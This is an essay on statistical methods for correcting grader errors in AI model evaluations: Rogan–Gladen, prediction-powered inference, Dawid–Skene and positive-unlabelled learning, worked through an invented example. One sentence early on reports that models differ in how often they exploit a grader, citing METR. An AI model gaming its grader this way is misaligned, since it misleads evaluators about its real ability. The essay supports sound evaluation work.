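Reviewing only the failures corrects only one kind of error. Suppose a second invented model has 650 recorded passes and 350 recorded failures. The tests were too lenient on 100 of the passes, which are really failures, and 50 of its recorded failures are spurious. Its true success rate is 60%, but an evaluator who checks only its failures will report

$$0.65 + 0.35 \times \frac{50}{350} = 70\%.$$

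The first model's true success rate is 70%, so the evaluator would call the two models equal even though one is ten percentage points better.

In general, checking only the failures overstates the success rate by the share of all runs that are false passes. This error cancels out when comparing two models only if both have the same share of false passes. That's a risky assumption when models differ in how often they exploit a grader, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

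The evaluator can avoid the problem by also checking a random sample of passes. If a share $h$ of the passes are false, the corrected rate is $r(1-h) + (1-r)g$. But a small sample can't rule out false passes. If reviewers check 50 of the 600 passes in the invented example and find no false ones, as many as 5.8% of the passes could still be false (a one-sided 95% bound), which would lower the success rate by 3.5 points.

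### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Checking both passes and failures for every new model takes a lot of work. If a grader makes errors at a stable rate, the evaluator can measure that rate once and use it to correct later scores. Epidemiologists have done this with medical tests since 1978, when Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula now called the Rogan-Gladen estimator.

Here a positive is a successful run. The grader's sensitivity $\alpha$ is the share of true successes that it passes, and its specificity $\beta$ is the share of true failures that it fails. If the true success rate is $\theta$, the recorded pass rate $p$ contains correct passes and false ones:

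$$p = \alpha\theta + (1-\beta)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + \beta - 1}{\alpha + \beta - 1}.$$

The grader in the invented example passes 600 of the 700 true successes, so its sensitivity is 6/7. With a specificity of 1, the formula corrects the recorded 60% to 70%. If the grader also passed 5% of true failures, the specificity would be 0.95 and the corrected rate about 68%.

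When a grader makes both kinds of error, the recorded score can be too high or too low. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Its recorded scores are too high for models with a true success rate below 75% and too low for those above it, which makes weak and strong models look more alike than they are.

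### When the correction becomes unstable

The denominator, $\alpha + \beta - 1$, is called Youden's J. It is the difference between how often the grader passes true successes and how often it passes true failures. The formula divides by J, so any error in the recorded rate grows by a factor of $1/J$. A one-point error becomes 1.25 points when J is 0.8 and ten points when J is 0.1. If J is zero, the grader passes successes and failures equally often, and its labels contain no information about the success rate.

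*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that a judge with high accuracy can still have a low J. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is 90% accurate but has a J of zero.

Errors in the measured sensitivity and specificity also affect the corrected rate. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) applied the correction to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. A separate study had found that the rapid test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave negative results for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected rate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the data were compatible with any rate from zero to almost 10%.

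About four-fifths of that variance comes from having only 32 uninfected people in the separate study, one of whom tested positive. If all 32 had tested negative, the corrected rate would have been 5.7%, more than twice the actual estimate.

The same problem affects model judges. A judge with GPT-5's error rates on the airline tasks would flag 236, or 59%, of the 400 recorded failures in the invented example. If a positive is now a spurious failure, the sensitivity is 0.92, the specificity is 0.52, and

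$$\frac{0.59 + 0.52 - 1}{0.92 + 0.52 - 1} = \frac{0.11}{0.44} = 25\%.$$

That is the correct spurious share, and it gives a success rate of 70%. But specificity estimated from 25 sound tasks has a standard error of about 10 points, which alone would add nearly 7 points to the standard error of the success rate. Checking 100 failures by hand and ignoring the judge would be about three times as precise.

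The formula can also produce a negative rate or one above 100%. This can happen by chance in small samples, or because the measured error rates don't apply to the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets negative results to zero, which gives a possible rate but doesn't correct for error rates that don't apply.

If a grader flags no failures, the formula has nothing to scale up. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer transactions that detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns and flagged no failures in one batch. Without human checks of that batch, the judge's users couldn't tell whether the agent had worked well or the judge had missed every failure.

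Small error rates matter most when the property is rare. If one case in 1,000 is positive, a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1% gives nearly double the true rate, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026). Similarly, a few lenient tests could account for most of the recorded passes on a benchmark that models almost never pass.

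### Why error rates from one model may not fit another

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the new model's success rate differs from that of the model used to measure the judge, as long as the judge's decisions depend only on whether an answer is correct. But graders often react to other features of an answer. On CORE-Bench, for example, stronger agents failed because they used correct methods that the graders didn't expect.

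Suppose a stronger model succeeds in 80% of its runs, but the grader passes only 70% of those successes because the solutions are so unusual. Its recorded success rate is 56%. An evaluator who corrects this rate using the sensitivity of 6/7 measured on the first model gets 65%, and would rank the stronger model below the weaker one.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but the raw judge scores put it 12.7 points lower. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, increased the error. It put Gemma 33 points lower, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points lower, which excluded the true difference.

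The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen. Fiedler recommends that evaluators estimate J separately for each model and report the difference with a confidence interval. This would have revealed the problem in biology but might not have in mathematics, where the intervals for the difference included zero. In mathematics, the two models were practically tied, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

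Measuring error rates separately for each model avoids the false confidence but can make the estimate very imprecise. In the biology comparison, the resulting interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a newer method that Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines many automatic labels with a few checked ones. It doesn't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The "predictions" are the automatic labels, which could come from tests or a model judge.

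The evaluator draws a random sample from all the runs, passes included, and has reviewers establish the true outcomes. The average difference between true outcome and recorded label in this sample shows how far off the labels are, and the evaluator adds it to the recorded pass rate of the other runs:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p_{\text{rest}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(Y_j - \hat Y_j\right).$$

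Here $Y_j$ is the true outcome of checked run $j$ and $\hat Y_j$ is its recorded label. If 100 random runs from the invented example include ten spurious failures and no false passes, the average of $Y_j - \hat Y_j$ is 0.10 and the corrected estimate is 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.70. A false pass would count as −1, so the method corrects for both kinds of error.

A refinement called PPI++ starts from the checked runs' own success rate and adjusts it for luck in the draw:

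$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar Y_{\text{checked}} + \lambda\left(\hat p_{\text{rest}} - \hat p_{\text{checked}}\right).$$

If the checked runs have a recorded pass rate of 64% and the rest have 60%, the sample probably contains slightly too many successes, so the estimate should be lowered. The size of the reduction depends on $\lambda$, which the evaluator chooses to minimise the estimate's variance. In the invented example, the best value is about 0.68, which lowers the estimate by 2.7 percentage points. If the recorded labels don't help predict the reviewers' results, $\lambda$ goes to zero and the estimate uses only the reviewers' results.

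Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derived the variances of these estimators and proved that PPI beats Rogan–Gladen in large samples. Their formulas give these standard errors for the invented example:

| Use of 100 checked runs (invented example) | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Success rate among the checked runs alone | 4.6 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.9 points |
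| PPI | 3.4 points |
| PPI++ | 3.0 points |

Checking 100 failures gave 2.1 points, which is better than any of these. But this design leaves the passes unchecked, so its estimate is right only if every pass is correct.

PPI's correction, unlike Rogan–Gladen's, holds only if the checked runs are representative of the runs being scored. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge whose error rates stayed constant while the success rate differed between the checked sample and the test data, and found that PPI was biased but Rogan–Gladen was not. For a finished dataset, the evaluator can easily avoid this problem by drawing the sample at random from that dataset, so I expect PPI++ to be the safer default there.

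 Rogan–Gladen remains useful when the only checked runs come from an older dataset, as long as the grader treats both sets alike.

Most of the theory also assumes that evaluators don't use early results to choose which runs to check next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists newer versions that allow this.

### How well the corrections work for model judges

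Lee and colleagues tested their version of Rogan–Gladen on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs for six chatbots. The researchers measured the judge's error rates on a random 10% of the pairs, corrected its scores on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. The correction reduced the bias for all six chatbots, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate similar models.

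The human labels might give a better estimate on their own than when used to correct a judge. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85% for the correction to beat a simple average of the same number of human labels, even in the best case of a 50% success rate. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

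PPI++ avoids this problem in large samples because it can give a bad judge's labels little or no weight. With many judge labels, it reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction of about $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between the judge's labels and the true outcomes. A $\rho^2$ of 0.4 is equivalent to having about two-thirds more human labels, and a $\rho^2$ of 0.2 to having only a quarter more. Based on simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) considers a judge worthwhile from about 0.4 and too poor to use below about 0.2.

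Some strong models fall short of that. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 chatbot comparisons. If the two options won equally often and the judge's errors were symmetric, $\rho^2$ would be about 0.13. The researchers responded by training a classifier to predict where GPT-5.2 would agree with people, so they could filter out the other comparisons.

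Arawjo also warns against skipping the correction when agreement is high. In his simulations, significance tests on raw judge scores produced false findings, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One plausible reason is that a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias towards one model looks statistically significant. His software gives no results with fewer than 15 human labels.

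In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ with separate checked samples for each model was the only method that showed Gemma ahead. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points when the true lead was 4.8, and its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points excluded the true lead. When a judge barely distinguishes one model's right answers from its wrong ones, no correction is a good substitute for more human labels.

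### Estimating without checked labels

Sometimes an evaluator has no checked labels but several graders, such as a test suite and two model judges. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed a method for this situation in 1979, for combining the opinions of several observers. It estimates the graders' error rates and the true outcomes together:

1. Guess the outcome of each run by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as true, and work out the success rate and each grader's sensitivity and specificity.
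3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability that each run succeeded, which gives accurate graders more weight.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each run as a partial success according to its probability, until the figures stop changing.

Suppose half of all runs succeed and three graders each have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Two of them pass a run and the third fails it. The probability of this pattern is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 if the run succeeded and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 if it failed, so the run has a 90% chance of being a success.

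The method works because the pattern of agreement among the three graders contains enough information to estimate all the unknowns. Their verdicts can combine in eight ways, and the shares of these combinations must add up to 100%, which leaves seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns, namely the success rate and each grader's sensitivity and specificity. The evaluator also has to assume that the graders are better than chance, because otherwise swapping every success and failure would fit the data equally well.

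Two graders on one set of runs supply only three numbers for five unknowns. Siu Hui and Stephen Walter's solution, which veterinary researchers often use, is to apply both tests to two populations with different rates of disease. In an AI evaluation, these could be the runs of a weak and a strong model. The share of runs in population $i$ that both graders pass is

$$P_i(\text{pass, pass}) = \alpha_1\alpha_2\theta_i + (1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)(1-\theta_i),$$

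and similar equations cover the other three combinations. The two populations together supply six numbers, which matches the six unknowns (two sensitivities, two specificities and two success rates). The evaluator then looks for the values that fit all the equations best.

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out the conditions. The populations must have different rates, because otherwise the second population adds no information. The tests must have the same error rates in both populations. Fiedler's results make this doubtful when the populations are different models. The tests must also be conditionally independent, meaning that once the true outcome is known, one test's result gives no further information about the other's.

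The method also needs a lot of data. According to *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, which concerns a planned trial of a tuberculosis test for cattle, it takes about 50,000 samples to estimate a sensitivity of 70% to within roughly five points. When *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied Hui–Walter to machine classifiers on a breast cancer dataset, the intervals for the classifiers' error rates contained the correct values. The intervals for the cancer rate, which corresponds to the success rate in an AI evaluation, missed the correct value in both populations.

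### How shared errors defeat these methods

Conditional independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose three graders in the invented example all rely on the same faulty answer key, so each passes the same 600 runs and fails the same 400. The only values that fit this pattern are perfect sensitivity, perfect specificity and a success rate of 60%. The graders are all wrong about the same 100 runs, but they appear perfectly accurate because they always agree. More runs would make the wrong estimate look more certain without correcting it.

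Model judges may share errors even without a common answer key, since they have overlapping training data and similar training methods, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters. He asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, $k$ judges are worth about

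$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, practically the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

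Dawid–Skene and an accuracy-weighted vote closed at most 11% of such gaps across four datasets, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct answers. He had deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But on a separate test of choosing the better of two answers, the judges together were also worth only about two independent votes.

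Statisticians can add terms for shared errors to the model. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* does this for two blood tests on sheep and goats that measure the same biological process. But each extra term is another unknown, so the evaluator needs more graders, more populations or outside assumptions to estimate it. If the graders always agree, the evaluator can't tell from the data whether they are all correct or all wrong.

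A small checked sample can correct the estimated success rate. If reviewers checked a random 100 of the 400 runs that all three graders marked as failures, they would find about 25 successes, and the simple correction would bring the estimate back to around 70%.

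## Learning from confirmed successes and unlabelled failures

An evaluator can learn from a corrected success rate how many recorded failures are spurious, but not which ones. Reusing individual runs, for instance to collect good solutions as training data or to find tasks with faulty tests, requires an estimate for each run. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning can provide these estimates. It treats recorded passes as confirmed positives, meaning runs that truly succeeded, and recorded failures as unlabelled, since any of them could be a success that the grader missed.

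Other fields have the same kind of data. Bekker and Davis point out that medical records list the diseases doctors have diagnosed, but diabetes often goes undiagnosed, so a missing diagnosis doesn't mean the patient is healthy. Ecologists record where they have seen a species. Places without a sighting are unlabelled, according to *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026), because the species may live there unobserved.

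### What the method needs

PU learning assumes that every confirmed positive is truly positive. If some passes came from lenient tests or memorised answers, the classifier will learn to count similar runs as successes. An evaluator who distrusts some passes can keep only those that reviewers have checked as positives and move the rest into the unlabelled pool. This restores the assumption but lowers the label frequency, which is the share of true successes that have a confirmed label.

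The method also needs features, facts about each run that help separate successes from genuine failures. For a coding agent, these might include whether the agent's own tests passed, which files it changed, how closely its patch resembles accepted patches, and a model judge's score. If the features are uninformative, every recorded failure gets the same estimate, which is 25% in the invented example of 1,000 runs.

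Features should describe the agent's work and exclude the grader's output. In the pylint task, every run that ends in the import error is recorded as a failure, so a classifier given the error message would predict the recorded labels perfectly. PU learning would then assign each of these failures zero probability of being spurious, although many of the patches are valid.

### Elkan and Noto's result

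In 2008, Elkan and Noto, in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, showed how to turn the probability of a label into the probability of a true outcome. Let $s = 1$ if a run has a recorded pass, let $y = 1$ if it truly succeeded, and let $x$ be its features. An ordinary classifier that learns to separate recorded passes from recorded failures estimates

$$g(x) = P(s=1 \mid x).$$

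If every pass is correct, a run can have a recorded pass only if it succeeded and the grader recognised the success:

$$g(x) = P(s=1 \mid y=1, x)\; P(y=1 \mid x).$$

Elkan and Noto assumed that positives are selected completely at random (SCAR), meaning that every true success has the same chance of a recorded pass, whatever its features. That chance is the label frequency $c$, which is also the grader's sensitivity. The first factor is then just $c$, so

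$$P(y=1 \mid x) = \frac{g(x)}{c}.$$

This is the chance of success before anyone looks at the recorded label. For a recorded failure, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(y=1 \mid s=0, x) = \frac{(1-c)\,P(y=1 \mid x)}{1-g(x)} = \frac{1-c}{c}\cdot\frac{g(x)}{1-g(x)}.$$

In the invented example, $c$ is 6/7 and the factor $(1-c)/c$ is 1/6. A run with $g(x) = 0.5$ has a 58% chance of being a success if its label is unknown, but a 17% chance if it is recorded as a failure. With $g(x) = 0.75$, a recorded failure has a 50% chance of being a success. If SCAR holds, $g(x)$ can't exceed 6/7, and a recorded failure at that value is certainly spurious.

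Suppose the evaluator in this example knows one feature of each run, whether the tests the agent wrote for itself passed at the end. They passed in 560 of the 700 true successes and in 60 of the 300 genuine failures.

| Invented example | Agent's own tests passed | Agent's own tests failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded passes | 480 | 120 | 600 |
| Recorded failures | 140 | 260 | 400 |
| Recorded pass rate, $g(x)$ | 77.4% | 31.6% | 60% |
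| True success rate, $g(x)/c$ | 90.3% | 36.8% | 70% |
| Chance that a recorded failure is spurious | 57.1% | 7.7% | 25% |

The evaluator can observe the first three rows and needs $c$ to calculate the last two. The estimates are correct, since 80 of the 140 failures in the first group and 20 of the 260 in the second are really successes. Using one feature replaces a uniform 25% with two very different estimates, but the evaluator still can't tell which 80 of the 140 are the successes.

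The ranking of runs doesn't depend on the label frequency $c$, because both formulas increase with $g(x)$. An evaluator who only wants reviewers to start with the most suspicious failures can therefore sort the failures by $g(x)$ without knowing $c$.

Elkan and Noto proposed training a new classifier on true outcomes by including each unlabelled case twice, once as a positive and once as a negative, weighted by its probability of being each. A recorded failure in the first group would count as 0.57 of a success and 0.43 of a genuine failure. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) used this approach to find statements worth fact-checking. Its annotators tended to mark only very clear cases, and it assumed that pooling the statements marked by several annotators would give a random sample. That seems optimistic if the annotators agree about which cases are clear.

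### The unbiased PU risk

Another way to train on true outcomes is to change the quantity that the classifier minimises. During training, a classifier receives a penalty, called a loss, for each bad prediction, and the average loss over the population is the risk. Let $L^+$ be the loss on a run if it is a success and $L^-$ the loss if it is a genuine failure. With a class prior of $\pi$, the risk is

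$$R = \pi\,E_{\text{success}}[L^+] + (1-\pi)\,E_{\text{failure}}[L^-].$$

The evaluator can't calculate the second term directly, because nobody has identified the genuine failures. But the population consists of successes and genuine failures, so

$$E_{\text{all}}[L^-] = \pi\,E_{\text{success}}[L^-] + (1-\pi)\,E_{\text{failure}}[L^-].$$

Solving this for the missing term and substituting it into the risk gives

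$$R = \pi\,E_{\text{success}}[L^+] + E_{\text{all}}[L^-] - \pi\,E_{\text{success}}[L^-].$$

The first term is the penalty for failing to recognise successes. Under SCAR, the recorded passes are a fair sample of all successes, so the evaluator can use them to estimate this penalty. The second term treats every run as a genuine failure, which wrongly penalises the classifier for giving real successes a high score. The third term subtracts this excess penalty, which the evaluator can also estimate from the recorded passes.

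For a single finished dataset, the formula amounts to a set of weights. Each recorded pass counts as $1/c$ of a success and $1 - 1/c$ of a failure, and each recorded failure counts as one failure. In the invented example, the 600 passes count as 600 × 7/6 = 700 successes and −100 failures. Adding the 400 recorded failures gives 300 failures. Both totals are correct, even though nobody has identified which recorded failures are spurious.

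*When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) justifies these weights by showing that the average of $s/c$ among runs with the same features equals the true success rate. So $s/c$ can stand in for the unknown outcome $y$, and $1 - s/c$ for $1 - y$. The estimated risk is therefore right on average over repeated samples, provided that $c$ is correct and SCAR holds. However, some training software doesn't accept negative weights.

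### How flexible models exploit the negative weights

The negative weights cause a more serious problem with large neural networks. Under the common logistic loss, if a network gives a recorded pass a 99% chance of success, the loss for treating that run as a failure is $-\ln(0.01) = 4.6$. With a weight of −1/6, this lowers the total loss by 0.77. If the network raises the chance to 99.99%, the reduction doubles to 1.54.

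Hidden successes among the recorded failures are supposed to cancel this reward. For every six recorded passes there is on average one hidden success with similar features. A confident network receives the full penalty of 9.2 on it, about six times the reward of 1.54 for each recorded pass. But a flexible network can memorise which individual runs have a recorded pass. It then scores those runs very high and similar recorded failures low, so it gets the reward without the penalty. The estimated risk drops below zero, which is impossible for a true average of penalties, and the network has mostly learned to reproduce the recorded labels.

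Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, fixed this with a floor. The last two terms of the risk together estimate the loss on genuine failures, which can't be negative, so they replaced any negative value with zero:

$$\tilde R = \pi\,\hat E_{\text{success}}[L^+] + \max\left\{0,\; \hat E_{\text{all}}[L^-] - \pi\,\hat E_{\text{success}}[L^-]\right\}.$$

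In practice, a network trains on small batches. When a batch's estimated loss on genuine failures is negative, the algorithm adjusts the network to raise it, which undoes some of the memorising. The floor makes the risk estimate slightly too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the dataset grows.

In their first experiment, the researchers trained a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. With the unbiased risk, the training loss kept falling and went negative, but the loss on new digits ended higher than that of a network trained on only 100 labelled even and 50 labelled odd digits. With the non-negative risk, the loss on new digits stayed low and ended below that of both other networks. Each example's loss could be at most one in this experiment, so capping the loss isn't enough to prevent overfitting.

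The next experiments used four larger tasks with 1,000 labelled positives each. Only the unbiased version overfitted. The non-negative version also beat ordinary supervised learning on three tasks and roughly matched it on the fourth. However, the supervised networks had only about 250 to 560 labelled negatives, so the result doesn't show that PU learning can match supervised learning on a fully labelled dataset.

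Evaluators who use a simple classifier may not need the floor. According to Kiryo and colleagues, minimizing the unbiased risk usually doesn't cause overfitting if the model is linear in its parameters, such as a logistic regression on a dozen features of each run.

Theory also gives a rough idea of when confirmed genuine failures would be more useful than unlabelled ones. With $n_p$ positives, $n_u$ unlabelled cases and $n_n$ negatives, PU learning has the better error guarantee if

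$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{n_p}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_u}} < \frac{1-\pi}{\sqrt{n_n}}.$$

The invented example has a class prior of 0.7, 600 positives and 1,000 unlabelled runs, so the condition holds only with fewer than about 25 confirmed genuine failures. The comparison is between worst-case guarantees and assumes that the confirmed failures are a random sample. Still, it suggests that PU learning may be unnecessary if reviewers can confirm a few dozen randomly sampled genuine failures.

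### Two meanings of "unlabelled"

The term $E_{\text{all}}$ in the unbiased risk is an average over the whole population, which many papers call the unlabelled data. That name is natural if the data come from two separate samples. For example, an evaluator might collect known correct patches from human programmers and then take a random set of agent runs without looking at their grades. The agent runs are all unlabelled and represent the whole population.

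An evaluation dataset is usually a single sample, and its unlabelled runs are those left after the grader has removed the recorded passes. In the invented example, successes make up 25% of these remaining runs, compared with 70% of all 1,000 runs. An evaluator who uses $\pi = 0.7$ but averages the second term over only the 400 recorded failures will train a classifier that gives genuine failures too much weight, because they make up 75% of those 400 runs but only 30% of all runs.

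The evaluator can use either population, as long as they use it consistently. To classify any run, they should use 70% and include the recorded passes in the average over all runs. To classify only the recorded failures, they can use 25% and treat the 400 failures as the population.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that researchers often make this mistake in published comparisons. They test methods designed for two samples on a single sample without adapting them. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, these methods became less accurate as the number of labelled positives rose. Each label removes a positive from the unlabelled pool and moves the pool further from the population the method is designed for, which counteracts the benefit of having more labels.

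Wang and colleagues corrected the problem by putting the labelled positives back into the pool when calculating the second term. In one CIFAR-10 test, this raised the unbiased method's accuracy from 80.2% to 85.9% and the non-negative method's from 82.0% to 85.5%. The results include exceptions, although the paper describes the improvement as consistent. A method called Dist-PU gained about five points in that test but lost about one on a different division of the same photographs.

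The notation is also inconsistent. In *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, $\pi$ is the share of negatives in the unlabelled pool, which would be 75% in the invented example. The same symbol could therefore mean 70%, 25% or 75%, and software will accept any of these values without raising an error.

### Estimating the class prior

The formulas need either the class prior $\pi$ or the label frequency $c$. Their product is the recorded pass rate, so either one can be calculated from the other, but the recorded labels alone don't determine either.

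The data from the two groups in the invented example fit every label frequency from 77.4% to 100% equally well, and collecting more runs wouldn't narrow the range. At 100%, the class prior is 60% and no failure is spurious. At 77.4%, the class prior is 77.5%, and the spurious failures include all 140 in the first group and 35 of the 260 in the second. A lower label frequency is impossible because the success rate in the first group would exceed 100%.

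To choose one value, researchers add an assumption about the features. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, list the main ones, and all of them attribute as many missing labels as possible to a low label frequency:

- Successes and genuine failures never have the same features. This is the strongest assumption.
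- Some part of the feature space contains only successes, although the classes may overlap elsewhere.
- Some function of the features picks out only successes.
- The genuine failures aren't a mixture that contains the distribution of successes. This is the weakest assumption.

Elkan and Noto proposed estimating the label frequency as the average value of $g(x)$ among recorded passes that the classifier hasn't trained on. The two are equal if the classes don't overlap. In the invented example, the classes overlap, and the average is only 68%. Dividing the first group's recorded pass rate by 68% gives a success rate of 113%, a clear sign that the assumption of no overlap is wrong. With weaker overlap, the error might be too small to notice.

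If a group contains only successes, its recorded pass rate equals the label frequency, and no group can have a higher rate except by chance. The evaluator can therefore use the highest recorded pass rate as an estimate of the label frequency. In the invented example, the highest rate is 77.4%, which is below the true label frequency of 86% because about 10% of the first group are genuine failures. A better feature might pick out a group that contains only successes, and its recorded pass rate would be 86%.

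Chance can distort the estimate in a small group. For example, five runs that all have recorded passes would suggest a label frequency of 100%. A method called TIcE uses a decision tree to split the runs into groups by their features and find a group that gives the largest lower bound on the label frequency. This is more robust than taking the highest $g(x)$ of any single run.

A related approach starts with a classifier that flags some of the runs as successes. If a share $q$ of all runs and a share $r$ of the recorded passes have a flag, then under SCAR

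$$\pi \le \frac{q}{r}.$$

The bound is exact if the classifier flags no genuine failures. Flagging the runs in which the agent's own tests passed gives 0.62/0.80 = 77.5%, the same upper limit as before. A more selective classifier would bring the bound closer to the true 70%.

Bekker and Davis report a comparison of several such methods on 11 datasets. TIcE and a method called KM2 gave the most accurate estimates, but KM2 was too slow to run on more than small subsets. Bekker and Davis warn that most comparisons use artificial data that meet the methods' assumptions, so it remains unclear which method works best in practice.

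An AI evaluator can often do better by checking a random sample of recorded failures, which gives the class prior without any assumption about the features. The evaluator could also run independently written correct solutions through the grader and count how many it accepts. The benchmark's own reference solution is unsuitable for this because the benchmark's maintainers have usually made sure that it passes.

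### What a wrong class prior does

If the evaluator sets the class prior of the invented example at 75% instead of 70%, the label frequency becomes 80%, and the estimated chance that a recorded failure is spurious when the agent's own tests passed rises from 57% to 86%. A 5-point error in the class prior therefore produces a 29-point error for these runs. The evaluator will excuse too many failures if the class prior is too high and too few if it is too low.

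Even an estimate from a checked sample leaves considerable uncertainty about individual runs. If 25 of 100 checked failures are spurious, the 95% interval for the spurious share is about 16.5–33.5%. Across that interval, the chance that a failure in the first group is spurious ranges from 38% to 77%. A central estimate above half is therefore not a good enough reason to relabel every failure in that group as a success.

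Kiryo and colleagues trained classifiers with their method using class priors that were up to 20% too low or too high. On handwritten digits, larger errors gave worse results, and underestimates hurt more than overestimates. The best results came from a prior that was 10% too high on two other tasks and 20% too high on CIFAR-10.

They explain that a higher value moves the non-negative method further from the unbiased one, which had overfitted badly. An overstated class prior can therefore improve a classifier's decisions on new cases by accident. The resulting probabilities may still be wrong, so an evaluator shouldn't overstate the class prior when estimating how many failures are spurious. Bekker and colleagues show that setting the label frequency too low, which corresponds to setting the class prior too high, leads a model to overestimate how common positives are.

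### Picking reliable negatives first

Two-step methods try to do without the class prior. They search the unlabelled pool for cases that are almost certainly negative, then train an ordinary classifier on those and the confirmed positives. According to Bekker and Davis, this assumes that some classifier can separate the classes perfectly and that cases with similar features tend to have the same outcome.

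One technique hides some known successes, called "spies", among the recorded failures. In the invented example, the evaluator might mix 60 of the 600 recorded passes with the 400 recorded failures and train a classifier to separate the other 540 passes from this mixture. The spies' scores show how the classifier treats unlabelled successes, so the evaluator treats any recorded failure that scores below every spy as a reliable negative. With too few spies, the lowest spy score depends heavily on chance, and the evaluator may accept too many failures as genuine.

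Other techniques choose the failures furthest from any recorded pass, or look for clusters of similar runs that contain no passes. In the second step, some methods retrain the classifier repeatedly, adding more negatives each time. A mistaken negative can then cause similar cases to be added in later rounds. As a safeguard, one method stops when the classifier rejects more than 5% of the confirmed positives.

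Distance from the recorded passes is an unreliable sign of failure if the grader rejects correct but unexpected methods, as it did on CORE-Bench. Runs that use such methods would differ from the recorded passes, so a two-step method could select them as reliable negatives and train the new classifier to repeat the grader's mistake.

In the invented example, reviewers have confirmed 250 genuine failures, which an evaluator could use as the negatives. But if the reviewers confirmed mainly obvious failures, the classifier would learn to distinguish those from successes. It would learn little about runs with nearly correct patches, which are the kind that remain ambiguous.

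Bekker and Davis recommend two-step methods when the classes are very clearly separated, because the methods then tolerate some departure from SCAR. They expect methods that rely on SCAR to do better when the classes are separable but close together. If the classes overlap, as in the invented example, the main reason for using a two-step method no longer applies.

### Testing a classifier without true negatives

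Comparing the finished classifier with the recorded labels misstates its accuracy, because some of those labels are wrong. In the invented example, a perfect classifier would disagree with 100 of the 1,000 labels and appear to be 90% accurate, while one that reproduced every label, including the grader's mistakes, would score 100%.

Some measures are still available under SCAR. Recall, the share of true successes that the classifier finds, is about the same among recorded passes as among all successes. If the classifier predicts success whenever the agent's own tests passed, it finds 480 of the 600 recorded passes, so its recall is 80%. Precision, the share of predicted successes that are real, needs the class prior as well. With $q$ again as the share of all runs that the classifier flags and $r$ as its recall,

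$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{q} = \frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.62} = 90\%.$$

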